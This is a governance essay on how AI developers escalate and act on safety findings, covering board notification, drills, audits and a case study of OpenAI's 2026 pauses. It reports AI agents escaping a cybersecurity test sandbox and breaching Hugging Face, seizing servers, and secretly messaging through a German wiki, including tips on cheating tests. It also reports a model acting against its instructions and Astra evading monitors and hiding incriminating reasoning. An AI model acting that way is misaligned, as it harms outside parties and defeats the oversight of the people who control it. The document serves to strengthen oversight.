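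This makes the episode weak evidence about how a board would fare if it ordered a safety hold. Pausing one model is a much smaller demand on employees than accepting a new chief executive, and it is easier to undo. But a board depends on the company's engineers to carry out its order, and they will want to know the reason. Directors will be in a stronger position if they can show the engineers a log than if they can cite only a general loss of confidence. OpenAI's board now also has a milder option, since the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone.

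### How a finding reaches the directors

Most of what directors know about a model comes from the executives whose decisions they oversee. At OpenAI, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information management gives that board. If management gives the board nothing, he learns little. The safety committee can also demand reports, but its members first have to know there is something to ask about.

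Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so they have little legal reason to investigate further. This is fair to part-time directors, who cannot read the logs themselves, but the courts have set a limit. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report food safety problems to it. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so an AI developer's directors have a legal reason to set up a reporting procedure.

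Fixed triggers for notice are the simplest remedy, because they leave management less discretion over what to pass on. For a company that uses the three severity levels suggested earlier, a short list might be enough:

- The chair of the safety committee hears of any level 1 finding within 12 hours of the first report.
- The chair hears within four hours if anyone restricts or withdraws a public product for safety reasons.
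- The chair hears immediately if the chief executive rejects a recommendation from the responsible officer or the advisory group to stop a model or keep it off.
- The full board meets if the officer and the chief executive still disagree after two days.

Under the first rule, the chair would have heard of the Friday finding by 7.40 on Saturday morning. The deadline has to run from the first report, because if it ran from when the company confirmed the problem, as it does for Anthropic's notice of serious breaches, a slow investigation would keep the directors uninformed. The list also has to stay short, so if level 1 findings turn out to be common, the company could send a weekly summary of those that staff resolved within an hour.

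Triggers still depend on management to notify the board, so the responsible officer also needs to be able to contact the committee's chair directly. The two should speak regularly without other executives present, because an officer who has never called a director will hesitate to start during a crisis. The chief executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss the officer or cut their pay. Other employees also need a way to reach the board when management fails to act on a finding. Anthropic guarantees that a staff report will go to someone on the board only if it concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer. It could extend this guarantee to reports of any dangerous finding that managers have not acted on by the deadline.

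Executives may reasonably object that directors will hear unverified stories and start interfering in daily work, and some of that will happen. A company can limit it by sending every such call to one director, who may ask questions and convene the committee but may not give orders to engineers.

That director has to answer the phone at night, which is a lot to ask when most directors have other jobs. Anthropic, for example, announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board. A committee of three could take weekly turns, with alternates for holidays. The company should pay them for this duty and brief each of them on its current models before a turn begins. Directors abroad can cover the hours when their colleagues are asleep. The chair's message at 10 p.m. on Saturday in California would arrive at 7 a.m. on Sunday in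 Switzerland, where Novartis has its headquarters.

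## Drills, audits and outside assessments

In the Friday evening case, the engineer on shift has to stop the model's sessions because the duty officer and the deputy miss their calls. Nobody knows whether a real engineer would do this alone, on the word of an evaluator they may never have met, but a company can find out by running a drill. OpenAI and Anthropic both once promised drills, but dropped the promise by OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's version 3.4. No AI developer appears to have published the date, scenario and result of a drill.

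### Two promises to rehearse

Under OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practising default responses to foreseeable emergencies, and it wanted to learn how those responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". This aim goes beyond checking that contact details are current, because an engineer who knows how to stop a model may still hesitate when a launch is close.

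Sixteen months later, the change log of version 2 listed OpenAI's decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. Deprioritising drills does not necessarily mean abolishing them, but the rest of the document never mentions them.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), under the heading "Readiness", Anthropic committed to writing internal procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model has reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way past a model's refusals) or other vulnerability in a released model. It also committed to running exercises to make sure it was ready for them. Elsewhere in the policy, the company planned to warn staff in advance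 that training might have to pause. Such a warning takes almost no effort and probably makes a real pause easier to accept.

The governance chapter of version 3.4 lists eight commitments, which don't include the procedures or the exercises. Anthropic probably dropped both when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The policy's change log doesn't itemise that rewrite, and the entries for later versions don't mention exercises. The company may have moved the promise to its Frontier Compliance Framework.

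The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does not list drills among its main goals. Two of those goals would help with the earlier steps of an escalation. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, and to keep central records of all its critical development work so that AI can search them for signs of trouble. The company withholds parts of the roadmap from the public, and its broad goal of improving security by July 2027 could include drills.

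| Document | Drills | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | Independent audits of test results |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Deprioritised | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Exercises for incident scenarios, with no set frequency | A roughly annual review of whether the company followed its procedures |
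| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | The same annual review, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |

OpenAI still rehearses in some form. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who described "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. The spokesperson gave no dates or results, and Anthropic declined to comment. Discussing a scenario can reveal gaps in a plan, but it can't show how long people would take to convene, because they are already together. The wider industry planning that Curi describes is mainly political. Executives expect a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, to turn the public against them, and they are preparing for what Congress might do next.

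Companies may well hold realistic drills without publishing the results. An attacker would learn from a published failure where the company is slow, and lawyers might worry that it could become evidence in a later lawsuit. The lack of public results is therefore weak evidence that developers don't hold drills, though it gives outsiders no reason to assume they do.

There is an economic reason to expect developers to rehearse too little. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to respond when it fails, because everyone shares the benefits of a good response while a few organisations bear the costs. This seems right for disasters that mostly hurt other people, but it is less convincing for the Friday finding, where the developer's own machines and credentials are at risk and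 so it has a strong reason to want a fast response.

### What red-teaming leaves untested

The term "red-teaming" understates how much of the escalation path OpenAI's replacement for drills covers. In an appendix of illustrative examples, OpenAI lists tests in which red-teamers pretend to be a misbehaving AI agent, to see how often the monitors catch them. Other examples measure how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak and whether its human monitoring teams meet their response-time targets. Another assesses whether people with the relevant expertise understand a monitor's warning and act on it before significant harm occurs. A company that did all this would learn a lot about how well it detects problems, and less about how well it triages them.

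Red-teaming tests a developer's safeguards rather than its management. A developer that has done it would still not know whether the chair of the advisory group answers the phone on a Sunday, whether anyone has the authority to act while the chief executive is on a plane, or whether an engineer would carry out an order that ruins a colleague's week of work.

Six steps lie between the first sign of trouble and an order that takes effect. Suppose detection works 99% of the time and each of the other five steps works 80% of the time, independently. The whole sequence then works 32% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 33%, whereas improving each of the other five steps to 90% would raise it to 58%. These figures are invented, but a company that has worked hard on its monitors and never rehearsed the other steps could easily be in this position.

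Better red-teaming also gives managers more work. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with the outside participants who look for jailbreaks in its bug bounty programmes. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Serious findings could therefore arrive much faster, and someone has to grade each one and decide what to do about it.

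### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's annual third-party review is the outside check best suited to an escalation path. The reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were good, and so can ask for the rota, the phone list and the record of the last exercise without needing to understand the model.

But a reviewer can only compare the company's conduct with what it has promised. Anthropic promised exercises in version 2.2, so the reviewer could have asked for proof that they took place. Version 3.4 doesn't include that promise, so Anthropic could pass the review without ever having held a drill. Anthropic also doesn't commit to publishing the reviewer's conclusions. It could fix both problems by restoring the sentence about exercises and adding one about publication.

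OpenAI's beta framework called for independent auditors to reproduce the company's test results or examine its methods. The auditors might have discovered that a model was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, but their task did not include examining how quickly the company would act on that discovery.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that these developers use internally. METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report under quite different conditions.

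Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

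That finding matters for decision time because most of the delay in the Friday case came before a human had read the log. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on how the company monitors internal use distinguishes measures that block an action from asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity separately from the action. Late monitoring delays the start of escalation, however good the rota is. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and a review of a document can't measure how fast anyone responds to an alert.

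METR had much better access for the second review. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's freedom to reach that conclusion makes its review valuable, but it published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A review that takes this long can't help with a current emergency, though it can improve the company's procedure for the next one.

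Evaluators who work inside the company could be quicker. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access. An embedded evaluator could watch an entire drill and would be well placed to help when a real finding is hard to interpret.

Outside auditors can check claims about response times much more easily than claims about misalignment risk. If a company states that its duty officer answers within 15 minutes at any hour, an auditor can test this by calling. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the concern that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether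 a model might try to escape human control. This is persuasive for claims of that kind, but companies could publish response-time targets now, while the science of misalignment develops.

Published ratings do not yet verify whether companies hold the drills they promise. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so NVIDIA's promise of regular drills would have earned the same mark whether or not the company had ever held one. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute goes a little further by asking companies about their practices, but it relies on their answers. Either group could also ask companies when they last held an unannounced drill and how long it took to stop the model.

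A dated drill record would also help a signatory of the EU Code of Practice show that it has properly equipped the people responsible for severe risks. It would be better evidence than an organisation chart because it would show whether those people could do the job at a weekend.

### A weekend drill

The most informative drill for the company in the Friday case would be an unannounced call-out on a holiday weekend. Staff would know that the company holds such drills but not when. Two controllers would plan it, ideally one from the security team and one from outside the company. The responsible officer should not be a controller, because the officer is also being tested.

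The evidence in a drill has to be ambiguous. Suppose that at 2.00 p.m. on Sunday an evaluator receives a log showing that an internal model has sent 40 small files to the address of a supplier that the company stopped using last spring. The cause could be an old setting left in place, or the model could be copying data there to avoid detection. The controllers choose the true explanation beforehand, and in some drills it should be the innocent one. Otherwise staff will learn that they can pass by stopping everything before they investigate. A short hold would be reasonable in either case, so the controllers should judge how staff used the evidence as well as whether they guessed correctly.

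The sessions in a drill's log should be real, doing dummy work on separate machines, so that the engineer on shift can stop them. Many exercises end when somebody gives the order, so the company would not find out if the engineer's account lacked permission to carry it out.

At 2.00 on a Sunday afternoon, the chief executive gets a text message about the drill and then answers no calls until Monday morning. After an hour, the controllers might also take the chair of the advisory group out of the drill. If everything stops because two people are missing, the company has found an important weakness in its procedures.

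During a drill, calls to regulators, customers or the police need to go to a controller who plays the recipient, so that nobody files a false report. If someone decides to restrict a public product, the engineer shows that the control is available but doesn't use it. An agreed phrase ends the drill at once if a real emergency occurs. In a listed company, a rumour that a major model is out of control could move the share price, so participants need clear instructions not to discuss the simulated finding outside the official channels.

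Unannounced drills are hard on staff who think the emergency is real. A fair compromise is to tell them it is a drill as soon as the sessions have stopped. Surprise matters most for measuring how quickly staff impose a hold, and they can complete the remaining steps (the advisers' call, the message to the board and the decision to restart) knowing that it is an exercise.

A more ambitious drill would involve two companies. An incident can affect both, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which had its own security staff. Mengesha proposes that developers and other organisations exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they turn a warning into a decision. A joint drill would test whether the two companies' duty officers can find each other's phone numbers.

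### What to measure

The targets below come from the example rules in earlier sections. A company should set its own targets before the drill, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever happened was fast enough.

| Measure | How to record it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to each person | Phone records, including calls that nobody answered | Duty officer within 15 minutes, responsible officer within 30 |
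| Time to a hold | From the evaluator's first call to the order | 30 minutes, even if both duty staff miss their calls |
| Whether the order worked | Number of dummy sessions still running, and when the last one stopped | All stopped within a few minutes |
| Preservation of evidence | Whether someone saved the logs before doing anything else | Complete logs |
| Time to advice | When two advisers joined a call and when they wrote their recommendation | Two hours |
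| What the board heard | The message to the safety committee's chair, compared with the log | Within 12 hours, with no important omissions |
| How the hold ended | Who lifted it, who gave the second signature and what reason they wrote down | Two names and a reason |

Comparing the message the board received with the log is easy to skip but probably the most revealing check. Each person in the chain summarises what the last one told them, and uncertainty tends to disappear. An evaluator might report that the model sent 40 files to an unexplained address, and by the evening the chair might hear that engineers have resolved a configuration issue. If the controllers note what each person was told, they can find the call in which the meaning changed.

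Each failed target needs an owner and a retest date. Some failures are quick to fix, such as a duty officer's phone being on silent. An engineer's refusal to stop the sessions without a manager's permission indicates a problem with the company's culture, which is what OpenAI originally hoped its drills would expose.

### The case against drills

Drills take up the time of highly paid staff. If 12 people spend three hours on the exercise and two more on the review, and the two controllers each spend a week preparing, the total is about 140 hours. Two drills a year would take less than two months of one person's work. That is small for a developer with thousands of employees, although the participants are often the busiest people in the company, and some will resent losing a holiday. Too many false emergencies could also make staff slower to respond to a real one, which is a good reason to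 hold only one or two unannounced drills a year.

Staff also learn to recognise drills. A duty officer who sees a second suspicious log on a holiday weekend will guess that it is a drill, and a friendly controller may drop a hint. Varying the hour, the type of evidence and who is unavailable makes drills harder to recognise. Recognising a drill undermines it less than it seems, because the duty officer still has to find the right phone number and an engineer still needs the right permissions. The results will look somewhat better than a real response would, and the company should allow for that when interpreting them.

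The most serious of these objections is that drills can create false confidence. A procedure that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single drill, and executives who have seen it pass may stop worrying. It would pass four in a row only 6% of the time, but four drills could take two years or more. To be 95% confident that a procedure works at least nine times in ten, a company would need 29 passes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

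A company won't hold 29 full drills, but it can ring the duty phone at a random hour every week and have 29 results in under seven months. Engineers can test the stop control on dummy sessions just as often. Full drills are still needed to show whether the steps fit together, which small tests can't do. A drill that everyone passes comfortably was probably too easy, and the next one should be harder.

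OpenAI objected that red-teaming is more durable than drills, which is partly true. An automated test can run every day, while a drill records how one group behaved on one afternoon, and people change jobs. If OpenAI had held a drill in June 2026, the results would have been of little use by August, after it had divided the Preparedness team's work among other teams. But this turnover is also a reason to repeat drills after a reorganisation, because the new people have never used the procedure.

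Real incidents test people under pressure that no exercise can fully imitate, so a developer that has just been through several could argue that it needs no more practice. But real incidents tend to leave poor records because nobody timed the response, and the chief executive may have happened to be easy to reach each time. The developer can learn more from real incidents by recording the same times for each one as it would for a drill.

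## OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its models several times in the summer of 2026. It paused an internal model that had taken unwanted actions, shut down tests after its models broke into Hugging Face, halted some training for two weeks and limited work on the unreleased model Astra. In the two cases for which OpenAI has given dates, it stopped the work within a day of staff judging the problem serious. But in the Hugging Face case, staff reached that judgement almost eight weeks after the first sign, when the breach was already over.

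### The long-running model

On 20 July, OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model sometimes acted against its instructions. For example, it published a result on a public website when its user had asked for it only on an internal channel. OpenAI took the result down quickly, but outsiders had already seen it, and several used it in their own entries to a public competition. That did no harm, but the model's unwanted behaviour had affected people outside the company before OpenAI paused access.

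To decide whether to lift the pause, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July. A replay is a good condition for ending a pause because it tests the safeguards against the problem that caused the pause. It is an easier test than real use, though, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind.

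OpenAI hasn't given dates for the first unwanted action or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how long the decision took. It also hasn't disclosed who ordered the pause or who approved the return.

The repair covered too little of the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitors already covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the cybersecurity tests that led to the breach. On the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its security staff were discovering much worse behavior by other internal models.

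### Three weekend alerts before the first stop

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's incident report of 26 August includes a log of the main events, many timed to the minute. It is the most detailed public record of an escalation at any AI developer, and it shows several points at which someone could have stopped the models earlier.

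In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand the significance of those messages at the time. OpenAI hasn't said whether the team reported what it saw, or to whom.

On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff correctly traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop. The mistake was understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking, and the alert must have looked like one of the "benign positives" that security teams routinely see.

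The next alert came on Sunday 5 July, during the Independence Day weekend. A shared server had failed the night before, and staff found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. On 6 July they reported a flaw to the software's maker, and on 7 July the tests resumed. The security response was quick and competent, but staff treated the models' behaviour mainly as a server fault, and nobody seems to have required an explanation of that behaviour before the tests restarted. By 8 July the agents had internet access again, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

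The alert that finally led to a stop came on Sunday 19 July at 5.03 a.m. San Francisco time (12.03 UTC). Staff began stopping the tests at 10.37 a.m., five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, six days before the stop, so stopping the tests protected only OpenAI.

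All three alerts came on a weekend, and someone responded each time, so OpenAI's security rota seems to have worked. The failures came later, when the people who responded had to decide what the evidence meant and whom else to involve, so a better phone list would not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly from Hugging Face itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to an attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, one day after making the connection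 and ten days after the breach began.

### Completing the stop

The first order, on 19 July, did not stop everything, and the last known shutdown came ten days later. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the breach was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed.

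A company can avoid some of this delay by keeping a current list of where every copy of a model is running. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests by type of task or agent, which should help. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time.

OpenAI also paused a wider category of work. According to its post of 18 August, immediately after the incident it stopped its most capable models from running on research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a more restricted form "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the jobs one by one. OpenAI has given no dates for these steps, and some jobs were still waiting on 26 August.

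According to the incident report, "incident responders" began the first stop. The report does not identify who ordered the wider ones, although teams across the company reported regularly to executives. It describes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee only in connection with a later review of the investigation and repairs, and it does not mention the fast track.

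### How far outsiders could check

The company's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it wrote that they "should have" and acknowledged that weak escalation had contributed to the incident. Outside readers have been less hesitant to assign blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS, a firm that advises security professionals, states its view in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

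METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes all three alerts and the response on 19 July. The outside review therefore mainly covered why the models behaved as they did, and the public account of how staff escalated the problem is still OpenAI's own. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

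Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the reviewers were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood, who had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, so this dependence does not always prevent criticism. The choice of dates was probably a bigger limitation here, because even a reviewer willing to criticize OpenAI could not assess a decision outside the agreed period.

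Hugging Face largely agrees with OpenAI about the models' aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. People who grade such findings should therefore bear in mind that a model can do serious damage while pursuing a mundane task. The two companies disagree more about supervision. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI told reporters that it had always watched its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

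OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the company studied this incident closely while improving its monitors. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the test, and on 27 June staff let the test continue despite an alert.

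### The training pause and the Astra finding

In the 18 August post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra's cyberattack abilities.

OpenAI has not published when the two-week pause began. Its *Path to Astra* post places the pause after the Hugging Face incident, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman had already described a pause in training. If Altman meant this pause, it began between 20 and 30 July and ended between 3 and 13 August. In that case, it began at least a week before the Astra finding, so the finding could not have caused it. However, Altman may have meant the 25 July halt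 in training the model behind the breach.

The Astra finding has clearer dates. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had concluded the previous night that Astra might be Critical. The 18 August post dates the conclusion to 7 August, perhaps because staff reached it around midnight. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and announced the pause within a day of its conclusion. Work that already met the requirements could continue, so development of Astra never stopped completely. OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

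The restrictions ended in stages:

- The two-week pause was over by 18 August.
- On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, after it had put new safety and security requirements in place.
- On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.
- On 3 September it released Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), four weeks after first concluding that the model might be Critical.

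Four weeks was a short time to build and test new safeguards for the first model at OpenAI's highest threshold, but the hold wasn't necessarily careless. The company had moved many staff to security work, and it added an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone at the company may use it. That test directly improves on the process under which the long-running model entered internal use.

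OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The rule that staff must pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes depends on those monitors. If future models become harder to read, staff may not be alerted to activity they should pause.

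### Conflicting accounts of the August pause

On 18 August Forlini wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. In its own post that day, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The difference could have come from the press briefing, where, by Forlini's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treated the threshold as met. Two weeks later, OpenAI formally took the position that Astra presented a Critical risk.

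The claim that the August pause was the first is harder to defend, because OpenAI had described pausing the long-running model four weeks earlier. Forlini could reply that the earlier pause affected the use of a finished model, not its development. This difference matters little for judging an escalation procedure, since in both cases staff had to take a useful system away from colleagues. Counting the August pause as the first also overlooks the earlier one as evidence that the company can pause without public pressure.

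Accounts also differ on the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman attributed the slowdown to unreleased models showing "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath quoted by the blog thezvi. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) reports secondhand that researchers had flagged problems during a training run for an especially ambitious new model, and that the company's leadership then paused the run. The article dates the Hugging Face attack to late July, about two weeks too late, so its details need some caution.

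These reasons can all be true. But if the main one was misalignment in unreleased models, executives paused on their own judgement, not because a written rule required it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds by capability, and a badly misaligned model can fall well short of the Critical threshold. Future executives could see similar evidence and decide to continue. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since it wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

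### The German wiki

From May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers to exchange messages, including tips on cheating on tests. The company did not tell the public. OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September). Outside researchers independently found the activity in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts.

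OpenAI first said it could not comment on research it had not seen. On 5 September it confirmed the incident, acknowledged not having disclosed it, and promised that a framework for reporting such behaviour would follow within weeks. It argued that the case resembled others it had already made public and that the industry had no standard for disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lends some support to the second point, because the EU Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

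The lack of a standard is a weak excuse for not answering a direct question. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. OpenAI did send a report to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received one but would not say when. If the report arrived in August, OpenAI was more open with its regulator than with the public. The company deserves much less credit if the report arrived after the Reuters article.

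It is also unclear when OpenAI stopped the agents. The outside researchers found that the activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, and inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. The activity began in May and lasted about two months, so if the researchers are right, some employees knew by about July. Those employees may have acted quickly, but OpenAI has published nothing to confirm this.

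Four people told Reuters that colleagues who wanted a wider investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged any investigation. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct, but a direct line to a board member would help in disputes like this.

More such cases probably followed the wiki. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Outside researchers had again found this.

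### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The table covers the five episodes as far as the public record allows. Its entries for the training pause include the company's largest planned run.

| | Long-running model | Hugging Face breach | Training pause | Astra finding | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Not disclosed | An internal team in late May; security staff on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Researchers, according to a secondhand account | Unnamed testers and experts | Not disclosed |
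| When it was escalated | Not disclosed | To security leaders by 5 July; to executives on an unknown date | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Officials knew weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters |
| Who ordered the restriction | Not disclosed | Incident responders for the first stop; unknown for the wider ones | "Leadership", according to the same secondhand account | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
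| Safety Advisory Group | Not disclosed | Later review only; any role in the stops is unknown | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fast track | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Board's safety committee | Not disclosed | Later review only; any role in the stops is unknown | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Time to first restriction | Not disclosed | 5 hours 34 minutes from the 19 July alert; 22 days from the 27 June alert; about 54 days from the first sign | Not disclosed | Within a day of the conclusion | Not disclosed |
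| Time to public disclosure | At least several weeks | 1 day after OpenAI knew its role; 10 days after the breach began | Altman mentioned a pause by 30 July; full announcement on 18 August | Within a day of the conclusion | Weeks, and only after outsiders published |
| How the restriction ended | Limited access after replay tests, several weeks before 20 July | Job by job, on unknown dates | Pause over by 18 August; large run restarted on 28 August | Release on 3 September with stronger safeguards | Not disclosed |

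The times for the Hugging Face breach end at the first order to stop the tests. Staff had already taken a server offline on 5 July, but that was for repairs.

Of the 45 entries, 25 are completely blank. OpenAI may have good reasons not to name employees, who could face harassment or become targets for attackers. It could still publish job titles and say whether the advisory group met before or after each decision, since neither would help an attacker much.

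Some of the gaps may exist because nobody clearly had the relevant authority. OpenAI promised in its incident report to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, containing a model, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. It also promised severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate, and a clearer list of the teams that must take part. These are basic parts of an escalation procedure, and OpenAI was still working on them five weeks after the breach became public. It restarted its large training run two days after the report came out and has not disclosed who approved the restart.

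The row for the fast track is empty, even though OpenAI wrote that clause for sudden changes in its understanding of a model's safety and had at least two such changes in three weeks. Either staff used the clause and the company never mentioned it, or they managed without it. If they managed without it, OpenAI should find out why as part of its planned rewrite of the framework.

### Fast to stop, slow to recognise

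The Astra finding is the best evidence that OpenAI can stop work quickly when it sees a problem. The warning came from the company's own tests, no outsider had been harmed, and the pause came within a day. But this was an easy case for an escalation procedure, because staff had planned the tests and the framework already defined which result mattered. OpenAI also reached its conclusion less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, when legislators and reporters were watching. OpenAI paused the long-running model without any known outside pressure, which is also some evidence that it can stop work when it sees a problem, but without dates it isn't possible to tell how quickly the company acted.

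The Hugging Face record fits the less favourable reading, that OpenAI stopped only after its models had harmed somebody else. The company had three chances to act before 11 July, and its staff investigated on two of those occasions. The wiki case also fits this reading, because the agents had been writing to someone else's website for weeks before there was any sign that OpenAI had noticed.

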